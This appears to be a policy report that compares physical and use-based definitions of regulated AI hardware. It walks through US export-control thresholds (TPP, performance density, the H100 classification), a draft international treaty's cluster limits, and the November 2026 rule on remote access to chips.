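# Defining covered AI hardware: by physical characteristics or by use

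## What a definition of covered hardware has to settle

The United States restricts exports of the specialized processors that modern artificial intelligence depends on, and researchers have proposed registers, taxes and treaties that would apply to these processors. Every such rule must define its covered hardware, meaning the chips, servers or clusters to which it applies. A physical definition is based on measurable properties, such as the number of calculations a chip performs each second. A use-based definition is based on what the hardware does or whom it serves, such as training AI models in a data center.

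Physical and use-based definitions can treat the same chip differently, as the Nvidia H100 shows. Nvidia's product page offers the H100 for training AI models, running them, data analytics and high-performance computing, the large scientific and engineering calculations that supercomputers perform. An Nvidia datasheet adds chatbots and recommendation engines. The owner of a few racks of H100s could therefore train a language model in spring, serve it to customers in summer, rank products for an online shop in autumn and simulate weather in winter, without changing the hardware. A physical definition would treat the chips the same way all year, but a definition tied to training would cover them in spring and stop covering them in summer, and an official would have to find out when the training ended.

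### Chips, servers, clusters and the work they do

An AI chip is a processor suited to the large parallel calculations of AI, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) built for data centers or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). A server is a computer that holds several of these chips; H100 servers typically have four or eight. A cluster is many servers joined by fast links so that they can work on one problem, and a data center is the building that supplies them with power, cooling and network connections. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of computing power that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart.

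That is too loose for legal purposes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tighter definition in a draft treaty. It counts chips together if they share a location, if the links between servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if a network lets them share workloads. The treaty's controls begin above 16 H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single H100 chip. Two servers with eight H100s each in the same building are therefore not covered, but adding a third such server would mean all three are.

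Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, by running large amounts of data through it. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. A use-based rule has to define these uses, and the border between them, as carefully as a physical rule defines its units. The treaty text by Scher and colleagues, for example, counts any process that optimizes a model's parameters as training, including fine-tuning an existing model.

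### Total processing performance

The unit that US export law employs for a chip's speed is total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls on commercial goods, gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

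MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third, a step that dominates AI work. Datasheets count this step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is that of the longer number being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, its total is the sum of their results.

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (the format FP16), so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. The product page lists 1,979 trillion, which assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips zeros in the data. The US rule counts only speeds without sparsity, called dense speeds, which are half as high according to another version of the datasheet (Nvidia, 2024). Scher and colleagues get 15,824 because they round the dense speed to 989 trillion.

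The rule also requires calculating a result for every bit length and using the highest. The H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP stays about the same. On 64-bit numbers, which many scientific simulations need, its matrix units reach 67 trillion operations per second, for a result of only 4,288. An H100 that a weather service buys for 64-bit work is still rated at 15,840. TPP is use-neutral in that it doesn't depend on the owner's plans, but using the highest result ties it to the short number formats in which AI chips excel.

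The usual figure for a server or cluster is aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all its chips. Applicants for US export licenses have to state it, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile. An eight-chip H100 server has an aggregate TPP of 126,720.

### What a rule can test, and when anyone can see it

Besides speed, the measured properties include memory bandwidth (how much data per second a chip can move to and from its memory) and the area of silicon that delivers the speed. The designer knows these values first, but the factory may not know them. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, reported that chip foundries lack the technology to screen incoming design files for TPP and mostly rely on what the customer tells them. BIS therefore requires a fabricator or packager to presume that an advanced logic chip is controlled unless it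 can show otherwise, for example through a transistor count below 30 billion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS has since narrowed the ways to rebut this presumption. Anyone with a sample and a laboratory can test a finished chip. A January 2026 rule on exports to China of chips such as the H200, a later Nvidia model, requires third-party testing in the United States, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that a laboratory with no stake in the deal must check every shipment.

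A rule can instead classify a product by what its maker designed or marketed it for. The evidence for this design-purpose test is available by the time of sale, and much of it is public. CSET mentions press releases, datasheets and features specific to data centers, such as a high-bandwidth connection socket. Regulators can classify a whole product line once without examining any buyer, so the classification doesn't show what a given buyer will do with the product.

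The user's identity comes up at the sale and again at the border, and the seller usually has to establish it. Under current US rules, whether an advanced chip needs an export license often depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces this test to November 2023. The seller has to research who owns the buyer, and the finding no longer identifies the user once the buyer resells the chip or rents out time on it.

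Any form the law requires, such as a license application, customs entry or registration, can record a chip's declared use, but the official sees only the filer's statement. Actual use can be seen only once the chip is running, months or years after it leaves the factory, and the data center operator and the cloud company that rents out the machines are best placed to see it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that cloud companies already log chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw for billing and other business purposes. An outside authority has much less information. Electricity consumption can reveal a large cluster, but by itself it does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modeling, and software that classifies workloads has been shown to work only where the operator cooperates.

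Actual use is closest to what most rule-makers care about. But it can be observed only after everything else about the hardware, and the first to see it is often a party with a reason to conceal it.

### Coverage and permission

A rule can use one kind of test to determine which hardware it covers and another to determine what people may do with that hardware.

US export practice separates the question of which chips are covered from the question of who may receive them. Under the October 2023 rules, as CSET described them, a chip's technical figures and design purpose determined whether it was on the control list. The destination and buyer then determined how a license application was decided. CSET expected BIS to refuse a license to export an H100 to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia but approve one for a subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud in the same country, although the chip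 is covered in both cases. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November 2026 rule on remote access likewise starts with listed chips and then considers who receives computing power from them.

The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues goes further in the same direction. They see no sharp line between AI chips and other chips, so they define coverage by capacity. Hardware with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, must sit in a monitored facility. The rules inside the facility depend on how the hardware is used. The owner may run existing models. The treaty forbids training with more than 10^24 operations in total, requires approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted.

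Treating coverage and permitted use as a single question makes owners' claims harder to check. Suppose a registry covers only "chips used for AI training". An owner who says his chips simulate weather then doesn't have to register them or prove the claim. If the registry defines covered chips by their speed, the same owner has to register them and can then claim any exemption for weather work. The authority still has to check the claim, but it knows that the chips exist, where they are and whom to ask. Broad coverage is also easier to defend when permission is generous, because a weather service only has to file a form to continue its work.

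### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A definition can over-include, by covering hardware that the rule's purpose gives no reason to cover, or under-include, by missing hardware that the purpose requires. Suppose a government wants to cover chips that help train large AI models. It could cover every chip with a TPP of 5,000 or more, or every chip whose buyer declares AI training as its use. The limit and the four devices are invented.

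| Device | TPP | What the owner does | Within the purpose? | Limit of 5,000 TPP | Declared use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: data-center chip | 16,000 | Trains language models, as declared | Yes | Covered | Covered |
| B: gaming card | 5,500 | Plays games at home | No | Covered (over-inclusion) | Not covered |
| C: small data-center chip | 3,000 | Trains a large model with 20,000 such chips, as declared | Yes | Not covered (under-inclusion) | Covered |
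| D: data-center chip | 16,000 | Declares weather simulation, switches to training in the second year | Yes | Covered | Not covered (under-inclusion) |

Lowering the limit to 3,000 would cover device C, but also many more gaming cards. BIS seems to have faced this problem in 2023. In CSET's reading, officials wanted to lower a TPP limit from 4,800 to 1,600 to cover weaker data-center chips, but the lower limit alone would also have covered consumer gaming chips and discontinued data-center chips, so they added further criteria. Another way to cover C is to measure the total performance of a cluster. 20,000 such chips have a combined TPP of 60 million, nearly 3,800 H100-equivalents. But the chips reach that total only when one buyer orders or assembles them, so a check at the factory cannot detect it.

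A definition based on declared use can also cover too much. Read literally, a rule on hardware for "AI training" covers a laptop that a student uses to train a small image classifier. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from such rules, which in practice means adding a physical limit to the test of use.

A definition can also deter trade that it doesn't restrict. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) responds to a commenter who warned that firms without expert staff would "over-comply" and stop legitimate trade to be safe. BIS rejected the claim that only a handful of specialists could understand its rules, but it did simplify the calculations.

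### Export bans, taxes, registries and treaties

How much over-inclusion or under-inclusion a rule can tolerate depends on what it does to the hardware it covers. An export ban applies once, before the chip has been used, so the border check has to rely on properties, design purpose, identity and declarations. A chip that is wrongly let through is hard to recover. A ban that covers too much costs sales, and a member of Congress passed on to BIS a constituent's fear that foreign makers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap.

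An owner who is wrongly taxed can still use the chip and can get a refund, so a mistaken tax does less harm than a mistaken ban. An annual tax also lets the authority ask about use each year. Some taxes could work without a definition of AI because they would apply directly to the property the government wants less of. For example, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a small tax on generality or on high-bandwidth networking in consumer chips, to steer makers toward products that are hard to repurpose.

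Registration costs little per chip, and Aarne and Petrie conclude that the threshold for a registry of data-center chips can be comparatively low. A low threshold also lets a government extend oversight to weaker chips it has already listed if it later learns that they are dangerous. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes starting with unique identifiers and a registry for state-of-the-art chips only.

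In a treaty, covering too little hardware is a worse error than covering too much, because one hidden cluster may defeat the treaty's purpose for every party. Scher and colleagues therefore include any chips above their capacity limit that someone could configure to train or run AI, even if the chips were made for another purpose. Which less powerful chips to cover remains a matter of judgment. Aarne and Petrie think a treaty could probably exempt consumer GPUs, since no single buyer could hoard enough of them unnoticed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of verification methods for AI agreements, excludes consumer GPUs and ordinary processors from its scope and leaves the question of their danger to further research. The parties will have to revise any definition as chips and models change. Scher and colleagues provide for this by letting the head of the treaty's technical body change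 the cluster limit immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it.

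## The case for fixed physical properties

Sastry and colleagues compare data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power as inputs to AI development. They conclude that computing power is the easiest to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few companies make the chips. Their argument supports regulating hardware in general. Defining that hardware by its physical properties requires further premises: that someone can test a property before sale, that the result doesn't depend on the owner's honesty, and that the rule is the same for everyone.

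### Why hardware, and why its measurements

Training a leading model is detectable because it usually takes thousands of specialized chips, working as one cluster in a data center that draws a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centers had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. An inspectorate could visit that many. From outside, an inspector can judge a data center's size much more easily than what its computers are doing, which is a reason to base the rule on size.

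Hardware is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, for example by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply. Capacity that one person is using is also unavailable to anyone else. By contrast, anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues cite the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. But most people who use AI chips rent them from a cloud company, so keeping the chips out of a country doesn't stop people there from using them remotely.

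Quantifiability is the most directly relevant of the four properties to definitions. Officials can count chips, and every chip has a speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and rate of data exchange with other chips. US licensing already relies on such counts. According to CustomsMobile, applicants must submit a purchase order for advanced AI hardware, and BIS generally limits the license to the quantity on that order. Sastry and colleagues contrast chips with talent, where available measures such as citation counts favor some fields and older researchers. Training can also be quantified by the total number of operations it takes, but they noted in 2024 that nobody had fully standardized the methods.

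A concentrated supply chain makes the other properties easier to exploit. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for chips at the 10-nanometer generation and below. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-center GPU design. A rule applied to these few companies can reach nearly all advanced AI chips. Chips have no users yet when they are at the factory, so such a rule has to define the chips it covers by their own characteristics.

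### Testing, honesty and equal treatment

A laboratory can measure a finished chip before anyone sells it, but measuring at an earlier stage of production can give a different result. CSET notes that a die, the piece of silicon cut from a wafer, can have a different TPP from the packaged product. Each die in a multi-die package has a lower TPP than the whole package. A die packaged alone may have a higher TPP than the finished product, because makers often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging. A rule therefore has to specify the stage of production at which its limit applies.

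When a factory can't calculate a chip's TPP from the design file, a physical rule can rely on a cruder property that is easier to establish, such as transistor count. Since October 2023, BIS has expected foundries to investigate when the files point to a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use. In its January 2025 rule, BIS also planned to raise the maximum transistor count at which a chip is cleared. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the law firm ArentFox Schiff reported a ceiling of 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

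The claim about honesty holds for the owner of a finished chip, who can't change its classification by describing his plans, but it is weaker for the maker. BIS uses the theoretical peak rate and assumes that this is the highest figure the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure. A maker that understates the speed to escape the rule therefore also makes its product look slower to buyers. It could still publish a low figure and tell large customers the real one, which is why independent testing matters. The problem is worse earlier in the supply chain, because a foundry mostly has to trust the designer. Physical definitions therefore require trust in a few makers instead of many owners, and the makers' claims can be tested for as long as the chip exists.

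A measurable property also doesn't settle disputes unless the rule specifies how to measure it. Companies told BIS that there were several ways to calculate the speed limit in its October 2022 rule. BIS agreed that its technical notes didn't support a consistent interpretation, rewrote them and introduced TPP.

Equal treatment is practical in trade because the classification can accompany the product. BIS requires exporters to put it on the commercial invoice, including whether a chip falls in paragraph a or paragraph b of the control list entry. BIS reports that companies abroad had asked for more labeling of this kind. A buyer in a third country can read the classification without knowing who owned the product before, but would learn little about his own obligations from a label stating the first buyer's intended use.

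The drawback is that the rule burdens owners who do nothing of concern as much as everyone else. This matters more if they must move their hardware to a monitored site than if they only have to register it.

### The October 2023 limits applied to the H100

The US rule of October 2023, for example, combines TPP with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic dies in square millimeters. BIS counts only logic dies with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface. CSET explains that this typically means manufacturing generations of 16 nanometers or below. The area includes the small memories built into the logic die but not separate memory stacks. Newer designs and processes usually deliver more speed per square millimeter, so density indicates how advanced a chip is.

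The control list entry, number 3A090, places chips in paragraph a or paragraph b:

| TPP | Performance density | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | a |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | b |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | b |

Below a TPP of 4,800, the entry applies only to chips their makers designed or marketed for data centers. Data-center chips in paragraph a need a regular license for the destinations the rule covers. Those in paragraph b qualify for a lighter procedure, in which the exporter notifies BIS before shipping to China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

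A TPP of 4,800 corresponds to 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers, since 600 × 8 and 300 × 16 both equal 4,800. For slower chips, the classification depends on density. A data-center chip with a TPP of 2,000 falls in paragraph a if its logic area is at most about 338 square millimeters, because its density (2,000 divided by the area) is then at least about 5.92. A chip with the same TPP falls in paragraph b if its area is between 338 and 625 square millimeters, and the entry doesn't cover it if the area is larger.

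To classify an H100, the seller first checks the type of product. The entry covers integrated circuits with at least one digital processing unit, and BIS names GPUs among them. The H100's TPP of 15,840 is 3.3 times the limit of 4,800, so the chip belongs in paragraph a whatever its density. It would also meet the alternative test, a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 5.92, unless its logic area exceeded 15,840 ÷ 5.92, or about 2,675 square millimeters (a square about 52 millimeters on each side). The exception for chips made for other markets does not apply because it ends at a TPP of 4,800. CSET therefore treats the H100 as needing a regular license.

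The seller can complete this classification with a datasheet and a calculator, without knowing who the buyer is.

These limits probably still applied in December 2026. BIS corrected the entry's wording in February 2025, and a new rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), published by the law firm Holland & Knight on December 1, describes that rule as an expansion of the controls on chips in entry 3A090 and doesn't list new limits on TPP or performance density among the rule's significant changes. This evidence is indirect, so an exporter would still need to check the current text of the entry.

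### Why smaller chips do not escape

If a rule limits only speed, a buyer can get around it by ordering more chips, each slower than the limit, and connecting them. BIS introduced performance density to prevent this, after Nvidia had designed chips for China that stayed within the 2022 limits.

The density test makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a chip, because density is TPP divided by logic area and splitting reduces both in proportion. Suppose a data-center chip has a TPP of 16,000 and a logic area of 800 square millimeters, for a density of 20. If the maker cuts the design into four equal chips, each has a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 200 square millimeters. Each chip's TPP is now below 4,800, but its density is still 20, so it remains in paragraph a. To get each chip's TPP below 1,600, the maker would have to cut the design into eleven equal chips. Each would then have a TPP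 of about 1,455 and would not be covered when considered on its own.

Dividing a processor into smaller chips doesn't avoid the controls if the maker sells them on one circuit board. As CSET explains, US export regulations define an integrated circuit broadly enough to include several packages attached to a common board. The exporter therefore calculates TPP and performance density at the highest level of integration, up to and including the board. Eleven chips on one board, each with a TPP of 1,455, count as a single device with a TPP of about 16,000. The same reasoning applies to chiplets, which are small dies joined inside one package. This approach dates from the October 2022 rule.

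A classification that counted each chip separately would depend on packaging choices that make little difference to the buyer. Eleven small chips on a board can share work much as one large chip can, and the maker could move the boundary between "chip" and "board" whenever the rule changed. BIS also created separate paragraphs in nine other entries, for products such as computers and encryption equipment, so that building a covered chip into a larger product brings that product under control.

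Eleven small chips on eleven separate boards still fall outside the definition, and a government can close this gap only by measuring the cluster that the buyer assembles.

### Measuring clusters in the draft treaty

The US rule of November 2026 measures clusters by adding up TPP. According to Holland & Knight, it requires a license for exports to data centers that provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP of remote computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other places. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so 758 of them would exceed the threshold. The rule also adds together separate sites if their network connections let them operate as one pool, which applies to buildings the same approach used for circuit boards.

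The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) Technical Governance Team relies more heavily on physical measurement. They argue that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized and because leading models need thousands of them. Article II of a closely related draft, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the definitions in full.

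Article II calls hardware above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents a "covered chip cluster". The limit is 15,840 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (16 × 990), or 253,440 TPP (16 × 15,840). By coincidence, 15,840 is both the cluster's speed (990 × 16 chips) and a single chip's TPP (990 × 16 bits).

The tests for counting chips together differ in how easy they are to apply. An inspector can check whether chips share a location, or have links above 25 gigabits per second, by looking at the building and its cabling. The joint-workload test is broader, since it can cover servers in different cities with slow connections between them, but to apply it the inspector has to know what the operator is running, or at least what the operator built the network to do.

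Article II's examples of covered clusters include three H100 servers in one building, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 server, CloudMatrix 384 from the Chinese company Huawei, and a group of 32 Google TPUv6e chips. The common unit lets one limit apply to products from different companies and countries. The list ends with "every supercomputer", which would include machines that governments bought for physics or climate research.

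The notes on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website first justify the figure of 16 by training time. At half their peak rate for 8-bit operations, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations, the treaty's threshold for monitoring training, and two years to reach 10^24, its threshold for banning it. Someone with an undeclared cluster just below the limit could therefore carry out a training run that should have been monitored, but a prohibited run would be impractical.

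Ordinary owners should also fall below the limit. Few individuals can afford 16 H100s, and according to the notes, nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old game consoles. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares the limit to a well-funded university lab's cluster and puts the H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 H100s equal 48 to 160 such PCs. A large gaming venue could have more than that in one building. Article II counts GPUs as AI chips, so the treaty could cover the venue if read literally, even though its drafters meant to exclude most household and personal use.

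The drafters set the limit at 16 chips partly because lower limits would be even harder to enforce. They consider data centers with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably also relatively easy. They are unsure about 1,000, think the search may become quite difficult below 100, and expect even 16 to be challenging. Yet they also say the limit may have to fall to 8, the figure the book treats as clearly safe. A cluster's capacity can be calculated exactly, but the choice between 8 and 16 rests on estimates of danger and of what inspectors can find.

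A private owner could also collect chips that are outside any cluster and build an unmonitored cluster from them. The draft asks countries to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. It does not require registration of every chip outside a cluster, because the drafters expect few to remain unaccounted for once countries have cataloged the clusters.

The definition would affect owners with no interest in advanced AI. Existing large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of smaller covered clusters might have to move their chips into larger monitored facilities and use them remotely. The drafters don't consider this overly onerous, because cloud customers already work that way, but a hospital or laboratory with confidential data might.

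### Whether an "AI chip" can have a purely physical definition

The treaty measures a cluster's capacity in physical units, but its definition of AI chips depends on their purpose. Article II defines them as specialized circuits "designed primarily for AI computations" and gives GPUs and TPUs as examples. The term may also include hardware that wasn't originally designed for AI but "can be effectively repurposed". A note in brackets leaves a more precise definition to an annex.

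One part of this definition depends on what the maker designed the chip for, so it could exclude a graphics processor that happens to be good at AI. The part on repurposed hardware covers that processor, because it depends on what the chip can do. But the draft doesn't specify how well a chip must perform to count as effectively repurposed. Without a figure in the annex, two countries could disagree about the same chip and both claim to follow the treaty.

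The treaty's wording may avoid this problem. Article II covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster", and it describes a networked cluster as chips that meet one of the tests of location, links or joint workloads, without requiring that they be AI chips. On that reading, the limit applies to any sufficiently powerful group of connected chips. This would explain why the examples include every supercomputer, and it fits Scher and colleagues' view that no sharp line separates AI chips from others. It would also mean that the treaty does not need a definition of an AI chip to determine which clusters it covers.

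Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean high-end data-center chips "targeted at AI use cases", so their case for measurable hardware also starts with chips selected partly by purpose.

Some definitions don't refer to purpose at all. Article II has a wider category, "advanced computer chips", which covers every integrated circuit made with a process at least as advanced as 28 nanometers. An inspector could apply that definition without asking about AI, but it includes many ordinary processors. Entry 3A991.p of the US control list similarly covers otherwise unlisted circuits that perform 8 trillion operations per second or more. For 8-bit numbers, that is one seventy-fifth of the speed that gives a TPP of 4,800. In 2023 BIS made these chips eligible for a license exception for consumer communication devices, which suggests that the threshold is low enough to include everyday products.

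The top limit in entry 3A090 comes closest to a workable physical definition. It covers any integrated circuit with a TPP of 4,800 or more and doesn't mention AI. Purpose still influenced what BIS chose to measure. TPP counts the multiply-and-add step that dominates AI work, and BIS introduced the revised limits under a heading about ensuring control of chips for AI training. But BIS considered that purpose when it wrote the rule, so an official classifying a chip doesn't have to.

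A law can therefore define its covered hardware in purely physical terms, as long as it doesn't present them as the exact boundary of AI chips. The physical thresholds are a proxy for suitability for AI, so they will misclassify some chips. BIS acknowledged this in 2023, when it asked the public how to refine its parameters for chips that would raise no concern about training large AI systems.

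## The case for defining hardware by its use

A physical threshold is a stand-in for the risk that someone will use the hardware to do harm. The argument for use-based definitions is that a rule should address this risk directly. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS restricted remote access to chips in November 2026 out of concern that advanced computing could speed up the development of weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and upset the global military balance. These dangers all depend on what someone computes and who gets the results, which a chip's datasheet doesn't show.

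### What a measurement of the chip leaves out

Suppose two identical eight-chip H100 servers stand in the same rack. One ranks products for an online shop, and the other searches for weaknesses in the control software of power stations. Any physical limit covers both or neither. A regulator can exclude a gaming card that lands just above a limit by raising the limit or measuring something else, but no measurement of the hardware can distinguish these two servers.

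A government could cover both servers and make it easy for the shop to get permission. But it would still have to assess use when granting permission, and the shop would have to apply for permission it wouldn't need under a use-based rule.

The November 2026 rule requires a license for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this requirement depends on the item and its destination, regardless of use. A Brazilian weather service that orders H100 servers will therefore generally need a license, while a data center in Europe can keep buying the same servers for ordinary customers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS chose the five countries because it saw a high risk that chips sent there would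 end up with prohibited users. This is understandable, since officials can verify a destination more easily than a use, but it burdens buyers like the weather service.

Controls on shipments can also miss the use that a government cares about most. A second article on the rule in National Law Review (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced US chips as the US tightened its controls on China. Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in data centers elsewhere. Regulators cannot detect such rentals with a rule based only on a chip's location and speed.

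### Cloud providers as regulators of use

A chip maker usually deals with a buyer at the time of sale, while a cloud provider bills its customers every month, can change their terms and can cut them off. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments should use this ongoing relationship. Under its proposal, providers would secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and act against those who break the rules.

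Such a system allows conditions that nobody could attach to a chip at the factory. A government could let any customer with a confirmed identity rent up to 100 H100s, require ownership details from customers who rent more, and demand approval once a customer's training run passes a set number of operations. It could change these conditions when models become more dangerous, without anyone having to recall or reclassify hardware. A provider can also stop a service within minutes.

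US policy had begun to rely on data center operators before November 2026. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 BIS issued a policy statement on supplying chips to data centers that train AI models for companies from China or other embargoed countries. BIS treated such training as a warning sign of possible use for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The January 2026 rule on sales to China, as printed in the Federal Register, requires the recipient to screen its customers rigorously to prevent unauthorized remote access. An older control on supercomputer end uses had already restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market.

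Nvidia has set a condition based on who uses its chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, the company told data center operators in November 2026 that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. This is a weak limit for large sites, because an operator with 20,000 H100s could meet it and still rent 9,800 of them to Chinese companies.

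The argument for relying on providers is weakest where no independent provider exists. A company that trains models in its own data center would have to report on itself. Providers also earn money from the customers they would have to refuse, and a customer who meets strict questions in one country can look for a provider in another that asks fewer. A use-based rule therefore needs to include penalties for providers and apply in many countries at once, as the November 2026 rule is meant to do.

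### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster. It is an interim final rule, so companies must comply while BIS accepts comments until January 2027. BIS said in its announcement that the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

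The new section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a license to export advanced chips, reexport them or transfer them within a foreign country if the party doing so knows they are destined for certain data centers. These are data centers that provide, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Katten lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The requirement also covers servers that contain the chips and related software and technology. There are no license exceptions, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

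The data center can be in any country except the United States because, as National Law Review explains, chips installed in a US data center have not been exported. A Chinese company can rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering section 744.24, even though the use and the user are the same as in a data center abroad.

**The threshold in chips.** The 758th H100 takes a data center over the threshold, since 12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 is about 757.6. With eight-chip servers, 94 are below the threshold and 95 are above it. Newer products reach it with fewer units, as National Law Review's estimates show:

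| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 (a rack of 72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 (a rack of 72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. BIS guidance from May 2025 had directed exporters' attention to data centers above 10 megawatts. 758 H100s, at up to 700 watts each, draw only about half a megawatt, not counting cooling and other equipment.

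Yet a customer can do a lot of training below the threshold. On the assumptions in the notes to the MIRI draft treaty, an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations per second. At that rate, 757 of them would take about 15 days to reach 10^24 operations, above which the treaty would ban training.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't appear to depend on how long the access lasts. A company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds it, and one that rents 700 for a year doesn't, although the longer rental provides about 160 times as many operations. A rule based on use would count total operations, which a provider could calculate from its logs.

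It's also not entirely clear whose access counts. Suppose a data center rents 500 H100s to one Chinese company and 300 to another, unrelated one. Together they have 12.7 million TPP, but neither exceeds the threshold alone. WilmerHale describes counting the access that all covered companies receive, which would include both. Katten advises operators to track computing power for each customer group, which would fit a separate count for each. A cautious operator would add both companies' access together.

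**Linked data centers.** The rule counts linked sites together. Greenberg Traurig describes these as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The links can be digital or physical. If an operator gives a Chinese company 300 H100s at each of three linked sites, the company has 900, or about 14.3 million TPP, which puts the sites over the threshold together. If the sites weren't linked, each would stay below it. An exporter can't tell whether sites are linked from an address or a floor plan, because that depends on how the operator runs its network.

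**Indirect customers.** A data center can also cross the threshold without a Chinese customer. According to Holland & Knight, the rule applies if the exporter has reason to know that a customer from another country is training models for a covered company, taking part in such training or providing models to one. (The rule uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier BIS rules used "AI".) Suppose a French company rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to train a language model that it will supply to a Chinese bank. The chip supplier may need a license even though the data center's direct customer is French. This provision comes closest to the principle that whether a rule applies should depend on the purpose of the computation.

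A seller needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable. Not asking about the use is also risky, because a seller must be able to support its claim that it lacks knowledge with information about the data center's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone from a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center refuses or is unable to answer, BIS will presume that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

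This presumption gives data centers a reason to answer, because those that withhold information may lose their supply of chips. But the seller receives only what the data center has recorded, which may be false.

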